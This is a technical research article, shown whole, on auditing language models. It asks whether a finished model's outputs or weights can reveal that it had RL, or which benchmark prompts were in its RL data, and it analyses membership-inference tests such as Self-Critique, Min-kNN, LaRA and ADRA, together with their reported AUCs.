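*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses this equation to express a reward in terms of a known reference and a trained model. The equation also works with an invented reference. Let $q$ be any distribution that gives positive probability to the same responses as the final model $\pi$. If the reward is $\beta\log(\pi/q)$, the exponential factor is $\pi/q$ and the products $q\cdot\pi/q$ add up to 1, so the optimum of RL from $q$ is exactly $\pi$.

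Suppose a final model gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With $\beta = 1$, three different references all lead to it:

| Reference | Final probability ÷ reference probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.8, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.59, −0.11, −1.20 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 3, 1, 0.2 | 1.10, 0, −1.61 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

In the top row, RL sharpened a model that had no preference. In the middle row, it reversed the model's order of preference. In the bottom row, the model produced the same outputs from the start, without any reward. Entropy, similarity among responses, pass@k and anything else an auditor can compute from the outputs will be the same in all three cases.

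The requirement that both models give positive probability to the same responses excludes few pairs of models. A language model's last layer gives every token positive probability, so any two models with the same vocabulary meet the requirement, at least before sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens. However, the construction proves only that a suitable reward exists, which may be one that no developer would write down.

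### A supervised copy of an RL-trained model

The other argument concerns SFT. Suppose a developer trains model R with RL, then trains model S by SFT on unlimited samples of R's responses to every prompt. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) set out the relevant identity in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*. Apart from a term that S can't influence, the SFT loss is the KL divergence from R to S:

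$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_R}[-\log\pi_S(y\mid x)] = H(\pi_R) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_R\,\|\,\pi_S)$$

The loss is lowest when the divergence is zero, meaning S gives every response the same probability as R. S reaches that point if its network can represent R's distribution and training finds the minimum.

Now take any test that relies on outputs. The auditor sends queries, collects a set of observations $o$, and flags the model as RL-trained with some probability $\varphi(o)$. The true positive rate on R and the false positive rate on S are

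$$\text{TPR} = \sum_o P_R(o)\,\varphi(o), \qquad \text{FPR} = \sum_o P_S(o)\,\varphi(o)$$

R and S respond identically to every query, so $P_R$ and $P_S$ are the same and the two rates are equal. A test that flags R 95% of the time also flags S 95% of the time, and its AUC on this pair is 0.5. Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not help, nor does access to token probabilities.

S's training data came from an RL-trained model, so an auditor may settle for the weaker conclusion that the audited model, or one whose outputs it copied, had RL. The copying argument does not rule out this conclusion. The reweighting argument still does in principle, because a model could have had the same distribution from the start, but an auditor may find such a starting model implausible. The weaker conclusion will often be enough for a benchmark owner, as with the distilled model in the opening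 section.

Methods other than SFT can also produce the same outputs as RL. DPO aims at the optimum of KL-regularised RL without generating new responses during training. Rafailov and colleagues assume that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards. Under that assumption, with unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, DPO and RL end at the same distribution. An auditor who counts only online methods as RL therefore can't tell from the outputs which was used. The model may even have had no post-training. Korbak and colleagues point out that an operator can sample from a posterior by filtering an unchanged model's responses, for example by discarding any response that contains a curse word and drawing another. Someone who sees only the responses that pass the filter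 can't distinguish this system from a model trained to match that posterior.

### What research on inferring rewards proves

The main results of inverse reinforcement learning assume that the agent is optimising some reward, so a model-level auditor cannot use them to establish that it is. Even with that assumption, the agent's behaviour usually fits many rewards.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised every reward for which a given policy (a rule for choosing actions) is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) reproduces their condition for a finite set of states. Label the policy's chosen action in each state $a_1$, and let $P_a$ contain the probabilities of moving between states under action $a$. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action $a$,

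$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \succeq 0$$

Here $R$ lists the reward in each state and $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. The product $(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ is the value of following the policy from each state, so the condition means that switching to another action never leads to better states on average. The policy is optimal for any reward that satisfies this condition. A reward of zero everywhere always does, so every policy is optimal for at least one reward.

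A language model does not always choose a single best action, so results about randomised policies are closer to the auditor's problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for entropy. Up to a constant, an entropy bonus is the same as a KL penalty against a uniform reference, as in the top row of the table above. They prove that for any policy $\pi$ that gives every action positive probability, and any function $v$ of the state, exactly one reward makes $\pi$ optimal with $v$ as its value function:

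$$f(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}\mathcal{T}(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s') + v(s)$$

In this formula, $\lambda$ is the weight on entropy and $\mathcal{T}$ gives the chance of each next state. Since $v$ is arbitrary, the policy leaves one number per state undetermined in the reward. Every such policy is therefore optimal for some reward, whether or not anyone trained it with one. Cao and colleagues show that the reward can be recovered up to a constant by observing behaviour under the same reward with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. An auditor with one finished language model has no obvious equivalent of either.

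In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out exactly which changes to a reward leave various kinds of behaviour the same. For entropy-regularised policies, there are two such changes. One moves reward between possible next states without changing the average, which has no practical effect on text generation because the chosen token determines the next state. The other, potential shaping, adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state that is zero at the end of the response. When the discounted rewards are summed over a response, these terms cancel to $-\Phi(\text{prompt})$, which is the same for every response to that prompt. This agrees with a lemma in Rafailov and colleagues that two rewards differing only by a function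 of the prompt have the same optimal policy.

An auditor who knows the reference and $\beta$, and trusts that training reached the optimum, could therefore recover the reward for whole responses up to one constant per prompt. This would give the auditor a good idea of what the reward favoured. Without the reference, the problem is much less constrained. In the three-response example with a known $\beta$, the five unknowns are the three rewards and two of the reference probabilities (the third follows from the other two), but the final model supplies only two independent numbers.

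More data does not remove this kind of ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues already assume unlimited data from a correctly specified agent. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides guarantees for finite samples, but only for estimating one representative reward chosen from the set of compatible rewards. More samples bring the estimate closer to that representative, which may not be the reward the developer used.

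### How much imperfect training changes

Real SFT uses limited data. If R gives a response a probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance that it appears among 16 samples is about 0.16%, so S's probability for that response depends mostly on S's starting point and on how it generalises. Suppose the KL divergence from R to S is at most $\varepsilon$ for every prompt. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality then limits any test based on $n$ sampled responses:

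$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} \le \sqrt{n\varepsilon/2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the gap is at most 6 percentage points for 8 responses and 22 for 100. At 2,000 responses, the bound reaches 100 points and no longer rules anything out. Exact token probabilities could reveal the difference much sooner. In either case, the auditor has to know what the difference looks like, and an auditor who has only one model can't compare R with S. The bound applies even to tests designed by someone who knows both models perfectly, so an actual auditor is likely to do worse.

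Real RL also stops short of its optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the Bayesian reading holds as training converges, and that explicit KL penalties often give much the same result as stopping training once the model has drifted a set distance. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian account does not explain why, in one set of RL runs on human preferences, expected reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

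The way a model was trained may therefore leave traces that the formula does not predict. Huang and colleagues studied repeatedly training a model on its own samples, with a reward of 1 for every response. This reward contains no information, but they prove that random sampling error still lowers the model's expected entropy, provided entropy is a concave function of the weights along each update. The same reasoning applies if every response gets a reward of −1. Low entropy could therefore be a sign that a model was repeatedly trained on its own outputs, even if the reward contained no information.

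The reward and the reference still cannot be identified, because a model whose training stopped halfway is the exact optimum for some other reward. But real RL runs may produce only a small, recognisable part of all possible distributions. A test could be trained to recognise that part and do well on typical models. Its error rate would then apply only to the kinds of models used to calibrate it, which would not include a developer's careful copy of an RL-trained model.

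A test that reads the weights need not have equal true and false positive rates on R and S, because two networks can give identical outputs with different weights. But a working test may not exist, and in one case none can. Suppose a developer samples fresh answers from the model, gives correct ones a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and does not subtract the average reward. The resulting RL step is the same as an SFT step on the model's own correct answers, except possibly in size. Two developers could therefore run the same calculation, end up with the same weights, and disagree only about whether to call it RL or SFT.

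### What assumptions about the starting model can add

The reweighting argument allows any reference, however strange. An auditor may know enough about pretraining to reject most of them.

One reason to reject a reference is that RL could not have turned it into the final model. The formula only requires the reference to give positive probability to every response the final model can produce. To raise a response from one in a billion to 50%, its reward must exceed that of the others by about $21\beta$, which is a small gap if $\beta$ is small enough. But RL can only reward responses the model samples, and a one-in-a-billion response has about a one-in-a-million chance of appearing among 960 initial samples, the number per prompt in Liu and colleagues' main runs.

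*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models to produce a film quotation, rewarding only the full text. Qwen2-7B, which initially produced it about 3.5% of the time, learned the task after a plateau of about 40 steps. Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, never learned it. Models first trained to suppress the quotation also failed. The restriction applies to sparse rewards, which give no credit for partial success. Clay and colleagues report that RL can teach behaviour with negligible initial probability if the reward gives accurate credit for getting closer. An auditor who wants to exclude a reference on these grounds therefore also has to know something about the reward.

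An auditor might also reject the bottom row of the table, in which the model behaved this way from the start. If a model gives 95% probability to one exact phrasing of a long solution, and no plausible pretraining data would produce that, then post-training must have produced it. But narrow SFT could have the same effect as RL, so to conclude that it was RL, the auditor would need an equally credible account of the developer's SFT data. Assumptions about pretraining data have also become harder to defend now that some developers include trillions of synthetic tokens, as in *K2-Horizon*.

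### When the reward is known

If the auditor knows both the reward and $\beta$, the formula can run backwards to recover the reference:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi^*(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

For the final probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the rewards in the middle row of the table, the auditor divides by 3, 1 and 0.2 and recovers 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The answer is sensitive to $\beta$. If the auditor wrongly assumes $\beta$ is 2, the recovered reference probabilities are about 0.40, 0.34 and 0.26, which reverses the true order.

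Early stopping can make the calculation useless. Suppose the reward is 0 or 1, the stated $\beta$ is 0.001, and the final model answers correctly 90% of the time. Running the formula backwards divides the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1000}$, or about $10^{434}$, which gives a starting model that was practically never right. Training almost certainly stopped long before the optimum. If the developer used no KL penalty, as in DAPO, there is no $\beta$ to insert. The calculation also cannot show that RL took place, because it produces a starting model for any final model, including one that had no RL.

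A 0/1 reward does preserve some information about the reference even when $\beta$ is unknown. Suppose the reference gives three answers probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, the first two are correct, and $\exp(1/\beta) = 9$. The weights become 1.8, 0.9 and 0.7, which add up to 3.4, so the optimum is 0.53, 0.26 and 0.21. Accuracy has risen from 30% to 79%, but the first answer is still twice as likely as the second. (Entropy has also risen, from 1.16 to 1.46 bits, because the reference was concentrated on a wrong answer.)

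Someone who has only the final model, but is confident that the reward was 0 or 1 and that training reached the optimum, could infer that the reference had the form $(2a/3,\ a/3,\ 1-a)$, with only its accuracy $a$ unknown. If they also knew that RL had multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 9, they could divide the final odds of 3.86 by 9 to get 0.43, which corresponds to an accuracy of 30%. Without that factor, $a$ could also be 79%, in which case RL changed nothing.

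Huang and colleagues prove that an ideal update, one that picks the best distribution for a given penalty on moving away from the current model, multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded responses by the same factor. Practical training only approximates such an update. The arithmetic example in the opening section used ordinary gradient steps with no KL penalty, so A's widening lead over B does not contradict the proof.

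*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) attributes diversity collapse to two mechanisms, "selection bias" and "reinforcement bias". Selection bias arises because training can reward only the correct answers in a finite sample, and likely answers have a better chance of being sampled. Reinforcement bias means that, when it is fully known which answers are correct, each correct answer gains probability in proportion to what it had. Selection bias explains the collapse better, because a proportional gain leaves the ratios between correct answers unchanged, and the paper's measure of diversity among correct answers depends only on those ratios.

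In four draws from the reference above, the chance of seeing the first correct answer but not the second is 42%, while the chance of the reverse is 17%. If training finds only the first and multiplies its weight by 9, the probabilities become 0.69, 0.04 and 0.27. The second answer loses more than half its probability even though it is correct. An auditor who assumed that the ratio between the two correct answers had stayed fixed would infer that the reference favoured the first by 18 to 1, when the true figure was 2 to 1.

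## Testing which prompts were used, from the final model alone

An auditor without the pre-RL checkpoint cannot see how a model's behaviour on a prompt changed, so several tests published since October 2025 compare its behaviour across prompts instead. The auditor measures how rigid the model's responses are on a suspect prompt and on prompts the developer did not use, and treats unusual rigidity on the suspect prompt as a sign of training. This reasoning holds only if the model's responses to both kinds of prompt would have been equally varied without training on either. Like other prompt-level tests, it also assumes that the model had RL.

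The two best-documented tests, Self-Critique and Min-kNN Distance, have reported average AUCs of about 0.70. Other researchers have since found Self-Critique to be close to guessing, and half of the main evidence for Min-kNN comes from problem sets that differ in other ways besides whether the developer used them. Lacking the pre-RL checkpoint probably also reduces accuracy. Liu and colleagues, whose DIBA test relies on that checkpoint, note that calibrating a score against the base model can give a clearer signal of whether a prompt was used in training.

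### Self-Critique

RL lowers entropy on prompts outside the training set as well as on those inside it, so low entropy alone does not identify a training prompt. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, therefore test whether the model produces a different solution on request. Self-Critique has three steps:

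1. Give the model the problem and record its answer, always taking the most likely next token (greedy decoding). Compute the entropy at each token.
2. Give the model the problem again along with that answer, and ask for a response that "follows a different reasoning path or provides an alternative solution". Compute the entropy at each token of the new response.
3. Measure how similar the two entropy sequences are. High similarity counts as evidence that the problem was in the RL data.

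The similarity score pads the shorter sequence with zeros, takes the cosine between the two, and multiplies it by the ratio of their lengths:

$$\text{score} = \frac{E_1\cdot E_2}{\|E_1\|\,\|E_2\|}\times\frac{\min(|E_1|,|E_2|)}{\max(|E_1|,|E_2|)}$$

Suppose the first response has four tokens with entropies 0, 2, 0 and 1, and the second has three tokens with entropies 0, 2 and 1. Padding turns the second sequence into 0, 2, 1, 0. The cosine is 4/5, the length ratio is 3/4, and the score is 0.6. If the second response had the same entropies as the first, the score would be 1. The comparison goes position by position, so an extra opening sentence in the second response can lower the score even if the rest of the solution is the same.

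The first answer is essential. When Tao and colleagues left it out and asked only for an unconventional line of reasoning, the results fell close to chance. Greedy decoding also worked better than random sampling, which adds variation unrelated to training.

The test needs token probabilities, so an auditor whose interface returns only text cannot run it. It needs only a few probabilities per position. On one set of competition problems, the AUC was 0.70 with the three most likely tokens and 0.72 with the top 50.

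### How Self-Critique performed on RL-MIA

To evaluate the test, Tao and colleagues built RL-MIA, a benchmark in which they put some known problems into a model's RL data and held others out. ("MIA" stands for membership inference attack, a test of whether an item was in the training data.) Two of the benchmark's four parts use the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They added half of each year's 30 problems to a training corpus of about 46,000 problems and held out the other half. The remaining two parts use computer-generated logic puzzles, each with 50 puzzles in the RL data and 50 held out. One uses Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver works out who is lying, and the other uses SAT puzzles, in which the solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions.

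| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Knights and Knaves | SAT | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

The four rounded figures for the Qwen model average 0.69. Five older tests designed for pretraining or SFT data averaged between 0.44 and 0.59 on the same model.

Drawing members and non-members from the same year's competition is a sound design, but the samples are small. Tao and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.56 to 0.76 for the SAT result on Qwen. With only 15 problems on each side, an AIME result of 0.72 has an interval of about 0.54 to 0.90, by a standard approximation. It is also unclear how closely the member and non-member puzzles match. According to the main text, the members came from the puzzle datasets' training portions and the non-members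 were newly generated, but the appendix lists the members as 50 test puzzles.

Self-Critique also responds to DPO, which not everyone would call RL. Tao and colleagues applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct after training on preference data, and the AUC was 0.62 both for DPO and for PPO, an online RL algorithm. An auditor who gets a positive result therefore doesn't know which kind of training the developer used.

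### Problems the model saw in pretraining

A public benchmark may also have been in the pretraining data, so the model could be rigid on its problems before RL begins. Tao and colleagues examined this with GSM8K, which they describe as widely acknowledged to have leaked into pretraining data. They put half of its test set into the RL data of a 0.5B Qwen model. They then ranked the problems by likely pretraining exposure, using a perplexity-based score, and repeated the test on those with the weakest signs of exposure.

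| Share of problems kept | AUC, weakest signs of pretraining exposure | AUC, random subset of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 60% | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| 30% | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.54 |

The random subsets rule out sample size as the explanation. A benchmark owner would therefore do better to test recent or little-circulated problems than famous ones. However, the 0.88 figure comes from only about 130 problems, left after excluding nine tenths of the benchmark.

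### Min-kNN Distance

Min-kNN Distance, from Zhang and colleagues, needs only sampled text. It relies on the loss of variety that they measured during RLVR, which does not usually reduce a model to one way of solving a problem. In most of the 50 training prompts they examined, the responses fell into two to four groups with similar reasoning. An average over all pairs of responses would mix small distances within a group with large distances between groups, so the test uses each response's nearest neighbour:

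1. Sample 32 responses to the prompt.
2. For every pair, count the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one response into the other, and divide by the length of the longer one.
3. For each response, keep the distance to the response nearest to it.
4. Average the 10 smallest of these 32 distances. A low score suggests a training prompt.

Here is the same calculation for four short responses to 17 × 24, with distances counted in characters and the two smallest averaged:

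| Response | To A | To B | To C | To D | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: `340+68=408` | – | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B: `340+68=418` | 0.1 | – | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| C: `425-17=408` | 0.6 | 0.7 | – | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D: `480-72=408` | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | – | 0.4 |

A and B differ in one character out of ten, so the distance between them is 0.1. The two smallest nearest-neighbour distances are both 0.1, and so is the score. Averaging over all six pairs would give 0.48 and hide the near-duplicates. B's answer is wrong, but the score doesn't depend on correctness.

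Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four released RLVR models and four they trained on RL-MIA's puzzles. They compared it with Self-Critique and several other tests, the best of which was perplexity.

| Model | Min-kNN | Self-Critique | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Released models* | | | |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
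| SimpleRL-32B | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| *Controlled runs* | | | |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, Knights and Knaves | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Knights and Knaves | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, SAT | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SAT | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| **Average of all eight** | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

Min-kNN had the highest AUC on every model, including one trained with DAPO, which encourages exploration. Zhang and colleagues report only AUC, so we don't know what share of training prompts Min-kNN catches at a low false positive rate. If the scores of training prompts and other prompts followed normal distributions with equal variance, a method with an AUC of 0.70 would catch about 6% of training prompts at a 1% false positive rate.

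Higher sampling temperatures made the test more accurate, the reverse of what Tao and colleagues found for Self-Critique. At the other extreme, greedy decoding would normally produce 32 identical responses to any prompt, so every prompt would score zero. An auditor therefore needs an interface that allows sampling at a nonzero temperature.

Code prompts used in RL were harder to identify than mathematics prompts. On Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, which had RL on both, the AUC was 0.69 for code and 0.80 for mathematics. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because programs vary more in form than mathematical solutions do.

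When Zhang and colleagues paraphrased 300 of DAPO-Qwen-32B's training prompts, the AUC fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. This helps a benchmark owner who suspects a developer trained on rewritten versions of the problems, but it also means a positive result does not show that the developer used the exact wording tested.

### Members and non-members from different sources

For the released models, Zhang and colleagues took 300 members from each model's RL data. They took the 300 non-members from sets of mathematics problems: 60 from AIME 2024 and 2025, 100 from BeyondAIME, 100 from Omni-Math and 40 from MATH-500. If these were harder on average than the training problems, the model's responses to them would probably be longer and more varied regardless of which problems the developer had trained on, and Min-kNN would partly measure difficulty.

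Style could have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues cut responses off at 1,024 tokens and observed that models tend to restate the problem near the start. A long problem statement could therefore make two responses more similar by filling more of the compared text with the same words. Robustness to paraphrasing doesn't rule out either explanation, because a reworded problem is just as hard and usually about as long.

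Researchers have raised this objection to membership tests before. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) cites three earlier papers showing that differences between member and non-member text confound the measured accuracy of such tests. One safeguard is a blind baseline, a classifier that guesses membership from the wording of the items, with no access to the model. *From Representation to Readout* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses one. If the baseline does as well as the membership test, the result may show only that the two sets of text differ. Zhang and colleagues report no blind baseline.

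Perplexity averaged 0.67 on the released models, where the sets come from different sources, and only 0.53 on the controlled runs. This gap gives some reason for concern because a difference between the problem sets would produce it. Part of the gap may instead reflect the amount of training, since the released models probably had much more RL than the small controlled runs, in which each added puzzle occurred three times. On Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL, Min-kNN beat perplexity by no more than 0.04.

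The controlled runs are better evidence for Min-kNN than the released models, because the members and non-members are puzzles of the same type. The AUC averaged 0.68 in these runs, against 0.72 for the released models, so differences between problem sets can't account for the whole signal. The runs cover two 7B models and two kinds of puzzle, with 100 test items each, and the lowest AUC was 0.57.

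Zhang and colleagues' own training run supports the same conclusion. The gap in recurring reasoning fragments, described in the opening section, appeared only as training continued. For 45% of the training prompts, the responses fell into no more than two groups, compared with 22% of the other prompts. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the GSM8K experiment, in which members and non-members come from the same test set. Min-kNN did better on problems with weaker signs of pretraining exposure, as Self-Critique had.

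Dai and colleagues matched their prompts even more closely. They took 64 members and 64 non-members from the MATH-500 problems that the starting model solved on some attempts but not all. The members made up a tenth of the prompts in a short GRPO run on Qwen2-7B. The model's success rates were 14.1% on members and 13.2% on non-members before training, and 17.0% and 8.8% afterwards. The final gap was 8.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 15.9). Because the two sets had similar success rates before training, an auditor could have seen this gap in the final model alone.

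Two tests based on the probability of the reference solution had AUCs of 0.49 and 0.50 on the same RLVR model. After SFT on the members' solutions, the same tests reached 0.91 and 0.92. RLVR made the reference solutions less probable by the same amount for members and non-members. Dai and colleagues did not try Self-Critique or Min-kNN on these matched prompts, which would have been a useful check on both methods.

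### Why measurements of Self-Critique disagree

Tao and colleagues report averages of 0.70 and 0.64 for Self-Critique, while Zhang and colleagues measured 0.51. The models and problems were partly different, but the two papers overlap on both kinds of puzzle with both 7B models:

| Model and puzzle | Tao and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Knights and Knaves | 0.66 | 0.53 |
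| Qwen2.5-7B, SAT | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, Knights and Knaves | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, SAT | 0.67 | 0.43 |

All four differences go in the same direction, and they average 0.16, so chance is a poor explanation for them together. It could explain any one of them alone, because each test has only 100 items.

The two teams trained their own copies of the models with the same learning rate, batch size and number of samples per prompt, so the training recipe is not an obvious cause. The cause may be how they ran the test. Zhang and colleagues state that they capped outputs at 1,024 tokens in all experiments and sampled at a default temperature of 0.7. If they applied these settings to Self-Critique, Tao and colleagues' results suggest that random sampling would have weakened it. The cap would also have removed the length penalty from the score whenever both responses reached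 it, because they would then have had the same length. However, Zhang and colleagues also write that their baselines follow Tao and colleagues' method, which calls for greedy decoding. Neither paper tests these explanations.

A third team's results are just as uneven. In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) measured an AUC of 0.70 for Self-Critique on Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, 0.44 on LIMR and 0.42 on Olmo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Math. When they continued the RL training of the Eurus model with the same members in the data, the AUC fell to 0.58 after one epoch and rose to 0.78 after two. Zhang and colleagues themselves found 0.75 for mathematics on the Nemotron model but 0.47 for code. Self-Critique evidently works in some settings, but no one can yet reliably predict which. A low score for a suspect prompt is therefore not evidence that the developer left the prompt out.

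### Exposure through a teacher model

Min-kNN also detects exposure through distillation, so a positive result does not show that the tested model itself had RL. On OpenR1-Distill-7B, the example from the opening section, Min-kNN had an AUC of 0.76, as high as the best result on a released RLVR model. On the same prompts, perplexity scored 0.70 and Self-Critique 0.65.

It is less clear that the similarity came from the teacher's RL, because the experiment has no comparison model trained on solutions from a source without RL. SFT on a few solutions per problem might by itself make responses similar. The non-member problems again came from a different source, so some of the 0.76 may reflect differences between the problems rather than the training.

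### Probing internal representations

An auditor with the final weights can look beyond the outputs to the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text. Gwak and colleagues' test, LaRA, assumes that a memorised problem reacts unusually strongly when key information disappears and unusually weakly when only the wording changes. The auditor generates several questions similar to the suspect one and blanks out important information in all of them. Three measurements follow at every layer:

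- how far the blanking moves the suspect question's representation, compared with the similar questions;
- how closely the direction of that movement agrees with the average direction for the similar questions;
- how much the representation varies across rewordings of the blanked question, again compared with the similar ones.

LaRA rescales each measurement using problems known to be clean, reverses the sign of the third so that higher always means more suspicious, and averages the results into one score. The similar questions are controls matched to the suspect problem in subject and form. Using them is better than comparing raw scores across unrelated problems, although the auditor still needs clean problems for the rescaling.

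LaRA's evaluation used 30 olympiad-level problems from each model's RL data as members and the 30 problems of AIME 2026 as non-members. AIME 2026 is too recent for the models to have trained on, but it comes from a different source, so the members and non-members again differ in more than whether the model trained on them. LaRA's AUC was 0.63 on the Eurus model, 0.80 on LIMR and 0.54 on the Olmo model. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught 19%, 46% and 4% of the members. Perplexity's AUCs on the same sets were 0.68, 0.73 and 0.49, which is higher than LaRA's on the Eurus model and not much lower on the other two.

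With samples this small, a score of 0.63 is not clearly better than guessing. The result also depends on the settings. Using three blanks instead of one raised the AUC on the Eurus model from 0.62 to 0.77, a larger change than most of the differences between competing tests. Gwak and colleagues also combined Self-Critique with LaRA. The combination reached 0.73 on the Eurus model, better than either test alone, but only 0.47 on LIMR, where LaRA alone reached 0.80.

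Dai and colleagues used a simpler probe, a linear classifier trained on one layer's representations of labelled members and non-members. On two subsets of the SFT data for Tulu 3, an open model with public training data, the probe's AUCs at the second-to-last layer were 0.55 and 0.61. Because the probe was tested on SFT data, these results are weak evidence about how well it detects RL prompts.

Their RLVR experiment on MATH-500 is more relevant. They measured how well a probe could predict the reference solution's tokens from the model's deeper layers, and whether training had changed this more for members than for non-members. The extra change for members was 0.042 in natural-log units after SFT but only 0.002 after RLVR. Measuring this change requires the starting model, but the result suggests that an auditor would find little by searching the final model's representations for traces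 of a reference solution that RLVR never used.

### Active reconstruction of training data

The remaining approach changes the model under test. Yin and colleagues' Active Data Reconstruction Attack (ADRA) uses RL as the auditor's tool, on the assumption that further training can bring out text that the weights have partly stored. The auditor splits each suspect text into an opening and a continuation, then takes a copy of the model and does the following:

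1. Show the model the opening and sample several continuations.
2. Compare each sample with the true continuation and with distractors taken from other candidate texts, using measures such as the share of matching words. The best match sets the reward.
3. Update the copy with GRPO and repeat.
4. Sample from the trained copy and score how much of the true continuation it reproduces.

The distractors keep the reward from simply teaching the model the true continuation. A model that has seen the text should still move towards the true continuation, while one that hasn't could equally move towards a distractor. In the ADRA+ variant, the auditor first uses token probabilities to estimate how likely the text is to have been in the training data, and gives the true continuation more weight in the reward when that estimate is high.

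Yin and colleagues tested the method on models that had seen the texts in pretraining, SFT or distillation. On a Tulu 2 model fine-tuned on AIME problems, ADRA+ reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.78 for the best test that did not change the weights. The members were problems from 2021 to 2024 and the non-members were from 2025, so differences between the years could have raised the AUC. On randomly divided olympiad problems, ADRA+ reached 0.71 without a reference model, about the same as the 0.70 of an older test that subtracts a reference model's loss.

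The distillation results are the most striking. For a student trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the main table gives an AUC of 0.98 (the prose says 0.97). The members and non-members used the same problems but had reasoning written by different teachers, so the test identified the text the student had copied. This could help an auditor who suspects distillation and has candidate reasoning from the likely teacher.

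None of these experiments involved prompts from an earlier RL run, and ADRA may not work on them. It needs a fixed text that the model trained on, but in RLVR the model trains on its own solutions, which an auditor will rarely have. The final answer is fixed, but it is often only a few characters long, and a model that can solve the problem will produce it without having trained on it.

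## Testing whether a model had any RL, from the final model alone

Comparing a model's behaviour across prompts can't show whether it had any RL, because RL also changes behaviour on prompts outside the training set. The remaining option is to compare the model with others, but they also differ in size, pretraining and SFT.

A search of the research literature found no test that uses only the final model to tell whether it had any RL and whose error rates have been measured on a range of models with and without RL. Prompt-level tests are no substitute, since the one from Zhang and colleagues also responds to distillation. That leaves several possible signs of RL: low diversity, recitation of training questions, habits that a reward would explain, and patterns in the weights.

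### Diversity after each stage of training

If RL were the main cause of narrow outputs, an auditor could set a cutoff for output diversity and call any model below it RL-trained. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) provides the best data for checking whether RL is the main cause. It measured 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released a checkpoint from every post-training stage. Two series of checkpoints, Think and Instruct, went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in turn. Think's SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two other models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, while Instruct's came from more varied sources. The RL-Zero models were trained with RL directly from the base model.

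Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt and converted each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Their main measure is the average cosine distance between pairs of embeddings, which is 0 if all the responses mean the same thing.

| Checkpoint | RLVR? | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Stories (WritingPrompts) | Contested topics (PRISM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
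| Base | No | 0.172 | 0.540 | 0.408 |
| Think, after SFT | No | 0.061 | 0.240 | 0.100 |
| Think, after DPO | No | 0.052 | 0.205 | 0.089 |
| Think, final | Yes | 0.051 | 0.199 | 0.091 |
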